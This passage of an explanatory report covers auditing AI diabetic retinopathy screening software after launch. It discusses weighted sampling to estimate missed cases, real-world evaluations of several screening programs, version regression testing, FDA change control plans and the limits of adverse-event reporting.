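The service therefore needs additional samples. It should follow up people the software flagged to count confirmed cases, which are needed to calculate sensitivity. It should examine some of the people whose images it rejected. It should also read more of the images the software cleared from people at higher risk, such as those with poor blood sugar control or scores just below the cut-off.

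These extra readings need weighting. In the earlier example of 8,680 clear results, 64 were wrong, half of them among the 868 people with the highest scores. If readers checked 300 of those 868 and 300 of the other 7,812, they would find about 11 missed cases in the high-scoring group and 1 in the other. Each missed case found in the high-scoring group counts as about 2.9 (868 ÷ 300), and each one in the other group counts as about 26 (7,812 ÷ 300). This gives an estimate of 58 missed cases, and a sensitivity of 88% if the software found 436. Finding one more case in the low-scoring group would raise the estimate to 84 and lower the sensitivity to 84%, so the service should report a confidence interval with the estimate.

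### What evaluations after launch have found

In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) evaluated Google's ARDA, which had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. They believe this is the first large evaluation of an approved AI product for eye care after launch. Many of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily.

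About once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, the team drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the program. Three American ophthalmologists graded each image without a depth scan, and the team kept only images on which the graders reached a consensus. The analysis covered 4,537 people at 45 sites run by ARDA's largest partner, Aravind Eye Hospitals.

For severe or proliferative retinopathy, ARDA's sensitivity was 97.0% (95% confidence interval 92.6% to 99.2%) and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four of the 146 people with severe or proliferative disease as moderate, but that grade also led to a referral, so all 146 were referred. No missed referrals among 146 people is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2%. When the team also counted macular oedema, 3.7% of 398 people, or about 15, were not referred.

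The study is good evidence that ARDA worked well in routine use, but excluding images on which the graders reached no consensus probably removed some of the hardest ones. The published figures combine four and a half years of data, so they do not show whether accuracy changed during that time. ARDA rejected 20.9% of images, while the graders found 13.1% unreadable.

An earlier Thai study, which Brant and colleagues include in their comparison, did find a drop when researchers ran the same algorithm on photographs from two successive screenings of one group. The algorithm's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease fell from 95.0% in the first round, with 5,738 people, to 90.1% in the second, with 4,148. The first round may have removed the most obvious cases, leaving newer and subtler disease for the second. The researchers used stored photographs, so this was not an audit of a working service.

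Other studies show that programs can perform poorly in routine care or under new conditions. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports that the Italian program DAIRET had a sensitivity of 59.5% for any retinopathy, compared with about 69% in other Italian diabetes clinics. Its misses may be mostly mild cases, which do not need urgent treatment. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a Zeiss program developed on photographs of dilated eyes. For the test, field workers in India photographed undilated eyes in people's homes with a handheld camera. The program labelled only 62.7% of eyes with referable disease as referable, although it may have rejected some of the others as unreadable.

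Small studies can miss a problem. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* tested IDx-DR on a group with few moderate cases and no severe ones, and excluded people with poor images. Such a study can estimate the false-alarm rate but provides almost no evidence about whether the software finds dangerous disease.

### Controlling updates

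Brant and colleagues warn that updating a program can make it worse. A regression test checks for lost accuracy by running the new version on images with known answers. The test's outcome can depend on how the maker counts people who got no result, as it did with IDx-DR version 2.3.

| IDx-DR on the same 203 people with mtmDR | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 173 | 171 |
| Wrongly cleared | 25 | 24 |
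| No result | 5 | 8 |
| Sensitivity among people with a result | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Sensitivity if no result counts as a miss | 85.2% | 84.2% |

The counts come from Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. The new version is slightly better if clinics refer everyone without a result and slightly worse if they don't. Totals can also hide individual changes. If a new version misses ten cases that the old one caught but catches eight that the old one missed, the total drops by only two. A regression test should therefore list every person whose result changed, and an expert should check the new misses.

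The FDA's rule requires a maker to define which changes need a new application. The maker can also submit a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA then reviews the planned changes as part of an application for the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then release those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

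The FDA's 2024 edition of this guidance lists retraining on new data and support for more camera models as possible changes. It recommends testing each new version against both the original and the last version, so that small losses don't add up. If each of five updates could be one percentage point worse than the last, the fifth could be five points worse than the original. The plan should state that the company will not release a change that fails its tests, unless the cause turns out to be unrelated to the plan, and explain how users will learn what has changed.

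The guidance is not binding, and a maker does not need a plan. The FDA's database lists none for iPredict-DR, for example. According to the FDA's clearance letter, the maker of iPredict-DR must still review, approve and document every design change, including those that need no new application.

A change plan cannot control a model that another company may replace at any time. The maker of an upload page built on such a model should use a fixed version, require notice of changes in its contract, and test any replacement before switching. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the replacement passes testing, the maker should stop giving results until it passes.

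### Why adverse-event reports cannot replace an audit

The FDA collects reports of harm linked to medical devices, but people can report only harm that they notice and connect with the device. A copy of the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* (TPLC) page for retinopathy-detection software, saved in May 2026, listed one report, from 2025. That report was coded for raised eye pressure and glaucoma, not missed retinopathy.

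Missed cases are almost certainly more common than that. Brant and colleagues cite an American database that recorded 3,440 uses of the billing code for AI retinal screening between 2019 and 2023. If each use was for a different person, 5% of those people had mtmDR, and the software missed 12.8% of those cases, then about 22 people in that database alone got a false negative result.

A person who is wrongly cleared usually feels well, and any disease found at the next screening looks like a new case. If the person loses sight years later, the eye doctor may not know that software once cleared them. A program that nobody checks is therefore just as likely to have no reported errors as one that rarely misses disease. An audit can find the missed cases, so the clinic can recall the patients for an examination and report the errors to the maker and the FDA.
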